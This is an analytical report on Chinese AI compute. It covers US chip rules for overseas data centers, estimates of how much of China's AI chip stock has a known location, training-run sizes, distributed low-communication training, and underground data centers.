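The governments that host the data centers are mostly cooperating with the US rule on AI chips. On November 18 Malaysia said that its data centers must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Six days later it advised operators not to host or serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed, the Singaporean firm under investigation over missing Nvidia chips. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) lists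 the steps Malaysia asked operators to take. 虎嗅网 reports that Indonesia has promised to enforce the rule and that Singapore is seeking trusted access to American chips. Malaysia is also considering a law that would make data centers disclose their operators and their imports of AI chips. If Malaysia published those disclosures, they could resolve much of the uncertainty about Nusajaya.

These governments have reasons both to comply and to delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. But Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), and some of those projects depend on Chinese demand. China is also applying pressure, and its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures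 on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Cutting off access without force

Chinese compute abroad is easier to observe than compute in China and harder to justify attacking, which matters more to a rival state than how much of it there is. Researchers can fly a drone near a campus in Johor, and a company that wants American investors has to publish its accounts. The data centers are in countries outside the rivalry, and the equipment usually belongs to non-Chinese companies. Destroying a cluster in Malaysia or Norway would be an attack on that country. The United States would also have little reason to do it, because it has influence over the chip supplier, the lenders and often the owner.

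That influence took effect within weeks of the new rule. An industry insider told Yicai Global on November 28 that Nvidia had informed partners including Dell and Supermicro that it was temporarily suspending server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal, but banks were asking for export control clauses before lending, which may give them a reason to find out who the final customers are.

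Stopping new shipments is easier than removing Chinese users from a cluster that already works. Owners who miss the February 2027 deadline for a licence for their existing clusters risk losing future shipments. That threat is less serious for an owner that has all the chips it needs and a long contract with a Chinese customer than for one that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips. The Carnegie Endowment writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new compute for five to seven years. The US government's legal position on existing clusters may also be challenged, since Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's assertions about them contestable.

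Cutting off a Chinese company's access to computing abroad can't undo training that has already finished. The company can copy a trained model home over the network in hours or days and run it on domestic chips. Losing access would hurt the company most in the middle of a training run, or before one that needed more chips than it had in China.

Chinese companies are already preparing for less access. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs*, 2026). An industry insider told Yicai Global that they would build with Chinese servers next year even if it meant slower progress and lower returns. The rule may therefore leave China with less compute in total, but more of it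 where outsiders find it hardest to see and no foreign supplier or landlord can cut it off.

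## How much of the estimated total has a known address

Public researchers can tie roughly 18% of the AI compute inside China to a particular site. That figure is the compute at four large sites that Epoch AI has measured, divided by ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e physically in the country. With other plausible totals, the share ranges from 9% to 28%.

### Counting the supply

ChinaTalk reached its national total by adding up four sources of compute:

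| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The first three rows cover the chips physically in China. The low ends of the four intervals add up to about 1.75 million and the high ends to 4.8 million, so ChinaTalk seems to have added the intervals to get the national one. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction, and the national interval is wider than it needs to be.

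Huawei accounts for 78% of the compute in Chinese-made chips, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they amount to only 70,500 H100e. ChinaTalk's author, Aqib Zakaria, trusts his estimate for Chinese-made chips more than those for smuggled and rented compute because he could draw on company reports. One news story can change the smuggling estimate substantially. His median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

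The count covers chips that sellers have delivered, and Zakaria did not subtract those that have since burned out. It is therefore a better estimate of how many chips China has acquired than of how many are running.

### Working back from demand

Nick Corvino's companion estimate for ChinaTalk has four steps:

1. Running Chinese models for their users takes about 237,000 H100e working around the clock.
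2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, and the work needs about 128,000 H100e.
4. Together that makes about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, and dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

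The largest item in the first step is business use, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino started from OpenAI's disclosure that around 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens (fragments of text) a year, and around 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, processing those tokens takes at least 41,000 H100e. He then added guesses for other American providers and assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much as American ones.

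For training, he increased the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model by half, because he thinks Chinese developers understate their compute. He then estimated that five large companies, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military-related organisations together do the equivalent of about 70 training runs of that size a year.

Zakaria and Corvino did not compare numbers until both had finished, so neither adjusted his result to fit the other's. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because the two counts could hardly have disagreed. The demand count assumes that 20% of chips are in use. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino considers that whole range plausible, and it covers nearly all of the supply count's interval.

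In the last step, Corvino also uses the 20% inconsistently. He describes it as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 H100e he divides by it already includes idle chips. The working chips would be the 237,000 H100e for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that total by 20% gives only 1.4 million H100e, which is below the supply count's interval. Getting 2.8 million requires assuming that four-fifths of China's AI compute is in transit, in reserve or otherwise out of service, which is hard to believe when Chinese developers complain of shortages.

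The two divisions turn every H100e of inference in the first step into about nine in the final total. Corvino's figure for surveillance, military-related and industrial uses, the one he trusts least, therefore adds about 410,000 H100e to the total, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggled chips.

### China's share of the world's AI compute

Published estimates of China's share of AI compute range from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a database of chips sold worldwide, based on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. Its total was about 20 million H100e when ChinaTalk made its estimate. Epoch AI divided those chips among their owners and found that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a third database, which uses customs records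 and domestic production, indicates that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

The 5% covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's figures can bridge most of the gap:

| Chips included | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus smaller Chinese makers and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips | 2.03 million | 10% |
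| Plus rented compute | 3.05 million | 15% |

The databases are therefore fairly consistent, but they don't independently confirm each other, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for Nvidia and Huawei chips from Epoch AI.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives an older figure of 15% for China. This is China's share of the AI supercomputers that researchers knew about across all countries, not the share of China's estimated total that has a known address. It depends partly on how much each country's companies disclose.

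### The share with a known address

Epoch AI estimates that VNET's Ulanqab campus has 123,000 H100e and Alibaba's Zhangbei site has 32,000. Huawei's Horinger campus has another 81,000. Together, the three sites have 236,000 H100e, or 13% of the 1.8 million in China. Huawei's Wuhu campus probably has between 81,000 and 97,000. Adding the midpoint, 89,000, brings the located total to 325,000 H100e, or 18%.

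The share looks too high because the dates do not match. ChinaTalk published its count in April 2026, when Horinger had one AI building in operation with 19,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's timeline. At that time, the first three sites had about 174,000 H100e, just under 10% of the total.

China's stock has also grown since ChinaTalk's count. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March, compared with the 650,000 that ChinaTalk included. The difference alone equals nearly 200,000 H100e.

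In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million H100e, about 1 million of it rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That leaves 3.6 million in China, twice ChinaTalk's figure. Six months of growth could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The institute's forecast of 8.8 million for 2027, made before the American rule on remote access, included 2.8 million rented.

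| Estimate of AI compute inside China | H100e | Share at three sites | Share including Wuhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, all low ends | 1.15 million | 21% | 28% |
| ChinaTalk, central | 1.82 million | 13% | 18% |
| Official total, September 2026, if 16-bit and dense | 2.6 million | 9% | 12% |
| ChinaTalk, all high ends | 3.0 million | 8% | 11% |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 3.6 million | 7% | 9% |

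For late 2026, a share of 9–16% is more realistic than 18%. The 16% figure adds only Huawei's extra chips to ChinaTalk's count, and the 9% figure uses the Institute for Progress's total.

The site estimates are uncertain too, but they affect the share less. Moving Horinger from the bottom of its interval to the top raises the central share only from 15% to 21%.

These percentages cover only sites that Epoch AI has measured, so other researchers may be able to locate more. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence company Strider and the nonprofit SCSP, includes a map of AI data centers in China. SemiAnalysis's commercial model of Chinese facilities may also locate more of the compute once it counts AI capacity separately. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, citing limited coverage and China's general opacity.

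The located share of China's whole supply, including rented compute, is harder to determine. The four sites have about 11% of ChinaTalk's estimated total of 2.8 million. That share would rise to 32% if Chinese companies used all of DayOne's campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Comparison with worldwide coverage

Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026 (90% interval 30% to 79%), measured against the total in its chip sales database. A year earlier, the first 13 sites had about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100e, or around 15%, according to Epoch AI. Coverage of China is much lower than the worldwide 46%, even though Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

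Part of the difference comes from the denominator, because the sales data has no separate entry for chips smuggled into China and leaves out the smaller Chinese makers. China's lawful imports and Huawei's sales through March 2026 add up to about 1.36 million H100e, and the four sites have 24% of that. This is the fairer comparison, but 24% is still below the bottom of the worldwide interval.

A few enormous sites make American compute easier to locate. Colossus 2 has four and a half times as much compute as the four Chinese sites together. The five largest American sites in Epoch AI's database total almost 4.9 million H100e, while no Chinese site that Epoch AI has measured has much more than 120,000. Researchers would have to find four or five more sites of that size to reach 46% of ChinaTalk's total for chips in China, or about 11 to reach 46% of the Institute for Progress's total. But the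 largest Chinese sites may be among those that nobody has found.

### Where the rest might be

About 1.5 million of ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e have no known address. Comparing each type of chip with the types that Epoch AI thinks are at the four sites shows where the gaps are largest:

| Chips | In China (H100e) | At the four sites | No known address |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 and H800 | 217,000 | None identified | 217,000 |
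| H20 and AMD chips | 246,000 | 32,000 | 214,000 |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 293,000 | 408,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | 204,000 | None identified | 204,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | None identified | 452,000 |

The four sites appear to have about 42% of Huawei's compute, or a third based on the higher sales figure for March. They have 7% of lawful imports. The loan documents from Shanghai give an address for roughly one smuggled H100e in a thousand. Epoch AI infers the chips at each site mostly from sales, so it could miss smuggled chips in a building it has already measured.

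Small and older sites probably account for most of the first row, since Epoch AI's database mostly omits data centers that opened before 2024. The row includes at least one leading developer's training hardware, DeepSeek's cluster of Nvidia chips from before the bans.

Small sites must also hold many of the missing Huawei chips. The industry ministry counts 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. If 48 of them are outside the four sites and each has 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, they hold about 370,000 H100e, a quarter of the missing compute. At Horinger's rate of power use, each would need about 16 megawatts, far below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI thinks data centers start to attract attention.

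The nearly 1.3 million H20s with no known address are most likely in leased halls. At Zhangbei's power use per chip, they would need about a gigawatt of IT power, which is too much for back rooms. Large cloud and internet companies were the natural buyers, and ByteDance, the largest commercial tenant, rents nearly all of its space. Analysts may already have mapped many of these buildings without knowing that they contain AI chips. Chips from T-Head and from Baidu's chip business, Kunlunxin, could be in similar halls, since their parent companies run large clouds.

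The smuggled chips can't be assigned to either group, because so few of the orders are known.

Some of the missing compute is at sites that have been publicly named but not independently measured. Huawei says it has AI hubs at Gui'an and Ulanqab as well as Wuhu, according to Gizmochina's *Huawei Cloud reports 250% growth in AI computing power* (2025). The article links a cluster of 160,000 chips to Gui'an. If they were all 910Cs, they would equal about 123,000 H100e and raise the central share from 18% to 25%. But the article also says the cluster had been running for more than two years by August 2025, and the 910C had been in production only since early 2024. The 160,000 figure may also be the largest cluster the design allows rather than the number installed, so the claim is too uncertain to include in the share.

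Other sites have a published size but no published address. Epoch AI's older list of GPU clusters includes Chinese ones, but it omits their names and rounds their values to one significant figure. Readers therefore can't match these clusters to buildings or check whether they are already in the total.

Z.ai's one-gigawatt data center also has no public location. At Horinger's power per chip, filling it would take about 620,000 Ascend 910Cs. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, and that shortages of memory and production capacity limit how many more it can make. So most of the site probably doesn't have chips yet. Even a quarter of it, if filled, would have about as much compute as Ulanqab.

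The missing compute also includes most of China's best chips for training. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the most advanced, closely linked in a handful of data centers. The other has about 7 million mostly weaker chips and only 50,000 advanced ones, scattered across several clusters. ChinaTalk argues that only the first could train the next generation of frontier models.

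Corvino thinks China's training clusters depend on H800s and smuggled Blackwells, but Epoch AI's estimates for the four sites include neither chip. He puts all Chinese training compute at 128,000 H100e, and the compute with no known address is more than eleven times that.

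## How many chips a training run needs and whether they must share a site

Chinese developers have trained well-known models on clusters that would fit in one ordinary data center building. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for its V3 model, released in December 2024. The 2.788 million chip-hours it disclosed imply that the cluster ran for about 57 days, and the cluster probably drew around 3 megawatts. Matching the largest American runs would take far more chips. Whether outsiders can find China's frontier training therefore depends on how large the runs become and whether developers can divide them among several sites.

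### The size of recent runs

Analysts measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A standard approximation for language models is:

Training operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Leading Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), for example, has 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

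Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a later version of K2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. It puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ but grades that estimate as speculative. Its figures for two American models of 2025, GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) and Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶), are also speculative.

The size of the Chinese models of 2026 gives a rough range for their training compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Training it on as many tokens as K2 would have taken about 1 × 10²⁵ operations, and training it on 40 trillion tokens about 2.5 × 10²⁵. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 49 billion active parameters. Training it on 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as V3, would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore probably larger than either.

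### From operations to megawatts

Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) on H100s. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ dense 16-bit operations per second, and the cluster achieves 40% of that:

Chips = 5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 16,000

At 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the cluster needs 21 to 24 megawatts of IT power. The assumed 40% utilization is realistic. DeepSeek's disclosed chip-hours imply that V3's cluster achieved about 34%, and at that rate the run would need 19,000 chips. Training with 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, could reduce the requirement to about 11,000 chips if the cluster reached 30% of its 8-bit peak.

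Power also depends on the type of chip. This table uses 1.5 kilowatts per H100e for H100s, the rate at Horinger for Huawei chips and the rate at Colossus 2 for newer Nvidia chips:

| Operations | H100e needed for 90 days | With H100s | With Huawei chips | With newer Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 24 MW | 34 MW | 14 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 | 240 MW | 340 MW | 140 MW |
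| 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 million | 2,400 MW | 3,400 MW | 1,400 MW |

The smallest run would fit in a site well under 100 megawatts, the size below which satellite searches become unreliable. Even a run the size of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 would need only about 21,000 H100s. Many Chinese sites could be large enough. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, the smallest size in the industry ministry's count of large facilities, could finish the 5 × 10²⁵ run in a little over six months if its chips worked as efficiently as H100s. They probably wouldn't, but a developer willing to wait longer could still use such a cluster.

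A run ten times larger, about the size of Grok 4's, needs twice the compute that Epoch AI estimates Horinger has. The largest site Epoch has measured in China, VNET's campus at Ulanqab, could finish that run in about four months using all its chips. A run a hundred times larger would need slightly more compute than Colossus 2 has, and nearly all of the 1.8 million H100e inside China in ChinaTalk's central estimate.

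Developers also need chips for experiments, abandoned runs and other work leading up to a final model. Epoch AI analyzed spending by OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai and found that final training runs used only a minority of research and development compute. A company that trains its flagship model on 16,000 chips may therefore have several times as many, and it can do much of the other work on smaller clusters elsewhere.

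### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. The groups then average the parameter changes they have calculated, and each group must apply that average before it can start the next step.

*Dion3* (2026), a paper on making training more efficient, works through an example with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it counts as having 1.1 trillion parameters. It assumes 2,048 H100s, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, and 67 million tokens per step. At 40% of peak speed, each step would take about 16 seconds. Moonshot did not report this set-up, but it gives a sense of scale.

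If two such clusters in different cities trained one model together, each would have to send an update for every parameter at every step. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 17.6 trillion bits every 16 seconds, or about 1,100 gigabits per second in each direction. Sending each step's updates over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take almost three minutes, so the chips would sit idle most of the time.

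Traffic inside the model is even harder to send over long distances. In a mixture-of-experts model, the sub-networks sit on different chips, which must exchange tokens in almost every layer. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that a chip can communicate while it computes, without slowing down, if it has one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H100 at its 16-bit peak would need about 160 gigabytes (1,300 gigabits) per second, more than the capacity of the whole link between the two cities in the previous example.

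Delay is another problem. Kimi K3 has 92 layers with experts, and a training step sends tokens to the experts and back in each layer, once to compute predictions and again to compute corrections. That makes 368 one-way trips. If the experts were 1,000 kilometres apart, each trip would take 5 milliseconds through optical fibre, so one batch would spend nearly two seconds in transit. Developers can overlap some of the delay with other work, but keeping each full copy of the model in one place is much simpler.

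By DeepSeek's rule, Huawei's Ascend 910C needs about 125 gigabytes per second of communication bandwidth. Huawei says each chip in its CloudMatrix384, a system of 384 linked 910Cs, has more than the required bandwidth, at about 392 gigabytes per second in each direction, but only to other chips in the same system. DeepSeek also tested its communication method on Nvidia and Huawei hardware, where it sped up running models by 1.5 to 1.73 times. The tests did not involve training, but they suggest that slower links handicap the 910C less than its specifications imply.

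### Training apart and synchronising rarely

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way around the traffic between copies in 2023. Their method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), lets each group of chips take many steps on its own before the groups compare results:

1. Every group starts with the same parameters.
2. Each trains separately for a set number of steps, often called H, on different text.
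3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the shared starting point.
4. The groups average these differences, and a second "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared parameters.
5. Every group takes the updated parameters and starts again.

With H at 100, the groups exchange data about a hundredth as often. They can also round each number in the update to 4 bits, and a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues. For the two clusters in the Kimi K2 example, the average traffic would be:

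| Method | Time between full exchanges | Traffic in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 16-bit updates | 16 seconds | 1,100 gigabits per second |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 16-bit | 27 minutes | 11 gigabits per second |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 4-bit | 27 minutes | 2.8 gigabits per second |
| DiLoCo, H = 500, 4-bit | 2.2 hours | 0.6 gigabits per second |

Distance between sites hardly matters at this pace of synchronisation. DiLoCo can tolerate delays of several seconds per synchronisation, according to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), while a signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres and back through fibre.

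Communicating less worsens training, because groups that train separately drift apart and averaging does not fully repair this. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes poorer aggregation as the trade-off for the method's lower communication. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured the effect on a small language model with two groups. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.1 with ordinary training, 35.4 with H at 128 and 36.4 with H at 512. With four groups and H at 128, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training, so differences of this size may be partly noise.

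A training run needs more compute as the number of groups rises. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results from Charles and colleagues in which going from one group to eight was like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to make up for it. By the same scaling, two groups would need about 14% more compute than one, and 10,000 groups about six times as much.

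### How a split run compares with known sites

This overhead is low enough that splitting a run across sites could make it harder for satellite searches to find. With eight sites, the 5 × 10²⁵ run would need about 24,000 H100s, or 3,000 per site, and each site would need less than 5 megawatts. A run ten times larger would need about 30,000 H100e at each of eight sites. With Huawei chips, that is 64 megawatts per site, still below the size that satellite searches catch reliably. Huawei could also do the larger run at its two known campuses, Horinger and Wuhu. If they have about 170,000 H100e together and used all of it, the run would take roughly 100 days.

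A developer can't hide the run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations by splitting it across small sites. Keeping every site under 100 megawatts with Huawei chips would take about 80 sites and 3.8 million H100e, which is more compute than even the Institute for Progress thinks is in China.

All of this extrapolates from much smaller experiments. It may be too pessimistic, since earlier work cited in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* found that the method scales predictably with model size and can match ordinary training. But nobody has publicly shown that the method works on a run of 10²⁶ operations.

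### Demonstrations and production runs

The largest public tests have passed 100 billion parameters:

| Run | Parameters | Set-up | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | DiLoCo over the internet | A finished model |
| Google DeepMind | 12 billion | Decoupled DiLoCo, four US regions | A demonstration |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Volunteers over the internet | A finished, downloadable model |
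| Orion-100B | About 100 billion | Layers divided among participants | Pretraining at this scale |
| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | Low-communication framework | A test of the framework |

0G, a company that builds decentralised AI networks, developed DiLoCoX with researchers at the Chinese carrier China Mobile. 0G itself says that DiLoCoX showed a framework could scale to 107 billion parameters, while Covenant-72B is a working model that anyone can download. Covenant-72B is therefore the largest finished model in the table. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* used another approach, in which each participant holds only some of the layers. Macrocosmos argues that the DiLoCo approach limits a model to what the smallest participant can hold in memory. That is a serious limit for volunteers with a few chips each, but not for data centers with thousands.

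The Google test is closest to what a large company might do. Google DeepMind (2026) connected the four regions at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed it says existing internet connections between data centers can roughly provide. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the method, which no longer makes the groups wait for each other. A central program merges updates from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, a single group spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for 16 separate groups. The real training runs used thousands of chips. The paper also reports that models trained this way did about as well as others after further training, a question earlier DiLoCo studies had mostly left open.

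Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the largest conventional runs. The largest active network it found would have needed about 21 months for the example run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth will not limit such projects soon, but that they are unlikely to gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. The difficulty of gathering chips applies to volunteers and small companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei already have chips at several sites and can pay for private lines between them.

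A company with fast enough lines between its sites may not need DiLoCo. Google trained Gemini Ultra, which it announced in 2023, across several data centers joined by its own network, and the groups of chips still synchronised at every step. A company with an excellent network can therefore already train production models across multiple sites. Training a frontier model over ordinary connections is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from smaller tests.

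### Chinese long-distance and mixed-chip trials

China has stronger reasons than most countries to make scattered chips work together. Asia Financial's *Beijing And Its AI Billions* cites a September 2025 Financial Times report that Beijing had directed China Telecom and Huawei to use their networking technology to link processors across the country and put surplus capacity to use.

Chinese carriers have also tried training models over long distances, and a national research network reportedly links computing sites over 2,000 kilometres. Training methods that synchronise every half hour can work at that distance. But a link between two sites shows only that they can exchange data. To judge whether it could support frontier training, an analyst would need to know how many chips took part, how large the model was and whether the run lasted for weeks without losing quality. A short test on a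 few hundred chips would not answer most of these questions.

Combining different makes of chip is harder than connecting distant sites. In ordinary training the fastest chips wait for the slowest at every step, and Nvidia's and Huawei's chips use different software for communication and calculation. Asia Financial expects integration to be tedious and expensive, and says many of the data centers probably fall short of the standards needed for efficient data transfers. The industry was still working on a solution. Huawei was developing an open-source technology to connect AI data centers, and an industry group that includes Alibaba and China Telecom held a three-day conference that month on creating a unified network.

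DeepSeek's tests are a more modest achievement. They show that one communication method works on either Nvidia or Huawei chips, but not that the two types can train a model together.

Low-communication training could avoid much of the difficulty of mixing chips by giving each site a single make. Sites would exchange only parameters, which every type of chip can store. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets groups of chips work at different speeds. A developer could in principle combine a hall of H800s with a larger hall of Ascend 910Cs, although small differences in how the chips round numbers might affect the result. If this worked at scale, some of the idle clusters that are too small or too old for a frontier run today could contribute to one.

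### Reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a program, and a grader scores them. Developers then adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same work as serving users. Chips that generate separate attempts don't need to exchange data.

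The generating chips need regularly updated copies of the model, but the copies can be slightly out of date. Epoch AI reports that developers often let them lag two to five updates behind. A copy of Kimi K3 with 4-bit parameters would be about 1.4 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line could deliver in 19 minutes.

The American company Prime Intellect tested this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines helped improve a model with 32 billion parameters, and those that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. At that ratio, a reinforcement learning run on 16,000 H100s would need only about 3,200 of them in one place, drawing about 5 megawatts. Prime Intellect later ran its larger INTELLECT-3 project at a central site instead of spreading the work out.

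Reinforcement learning is already a large part of how Chinese developers build leading models. For K3, Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes, small isolated computers in which the model could practise tasks, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Sandboxes like these need a lot of ordinary computing alongside the AI chips.

This weakens one of the clues analysts use to sort sites. Generating attempts depends heavily on fast memory, which is the H20's main strength. A hall of H20s that looks like an inference site could serve a chatbot's users during the day and produce training data for a frontier model at night. Alibaba's Zhangbei site may therefore contribute more to training than one would expect from its 32,000 H100e, and the much larger number of H20s at unknown locations may too.

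### Whether future runs will be easier to find

Frontier training runs are growing, which favours large campuses. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. In November 2025 it projected that if the trend continued, the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e. A Chinese developer could match that only by using most of the country's AI chips or by building sites much larger than Horinger. DeepSeek's planned gigawatt in Ulanqab and the industry ministry's goal of clusters with 100,000 or more chips both suggest a move towards large, visible sites.

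More efficient training, by contrast, reduces the number of chips and the power a run needs. *Kimi K3*, from the newsletter arxiviq, reports that K3's design gets 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as K2's did. Another gain of that size would cut the 5 × 10²⁵ run to about 6,500 H100s and 10 megawatts. Chinese developers have a particular incentive to find such savings. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If China's best models stay a few months behind America's but use far less compute, their training runs may remain too small to spot from the air.

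Splitting a training run across sites tends to have the same effect, but it requires extra chips and engineering. A company would probably still prefer one large site, so scattered training is more likely when power is short, the available chips are already in different places, or the developer has a reason to avoid depending on one building. That last reason matters to a rival planning to disable training, because a training method that tolerates breakdowns can also keep a run going after a site is lost.

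Researchers who design inspection systems for AI agreements already allow for training runs split across sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on rules for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which would cover even DeepSeek-V3's cluster if two months is long enough. It proposes that inspectors look for large, decentralised collections of chips as well as hidden data centers. It treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as monitoring devices attached to the chips, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Those methods could reveal a run spread over eight unremarkable buildings, but most would need China's cooperation.

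## Underground, underwater and deliberately hidden data centers

Satellites cannot photograph the roof of a data center inside a hill or on the seabed. Chinese companies have built both kinds, but the owners of the best-known ones announced them and showed them to state media. Researchers have studied data centers that a state deliberately hides mainly by working out how visible a hypothetical site would be.

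### Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou

Tencent revealed its Seven Stars data center in Gui'an, in Guizhou province, with an April Fools' joke about a high-tech goose farm, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*. State television broadcast footage of the construction. The site began trial operation on May 28, 2018, and Tencent said it would store its most valuable data there, according to TechNode's *Tencent to store its most valuable data in Guizhou* (2018).

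Only part of the site is underground. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) gives its capacity as 300,000 servers, 50,000 of them in five tunnels. The tunnels have just over 30,000 square metres of floor space.

Tencent wanted the tunnels for protection and cheap cooling, and did not hide them. They reportedly meet the highest civil air defence standards, and Tencent's founder called the site the safest data center in China. The company expected outside air to cool the tunnels for 70% of the year. Government inspectors found that the site used about 1.1 times as much power as its computers alone, compared with an average of 1.73 times for most new Chinese data centers.

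These accounts describe data storage and don't mention AI chips, though Tencent could have added some since. Guiyang Daily (2025) reports that the Gui'an cluster had passed 90,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, almost all of it for AI. That equals the computing power of about 91,000 H100s, but the cluster has 26 large data centers, and the total doesn't show how much, if any, is in the tunnels.

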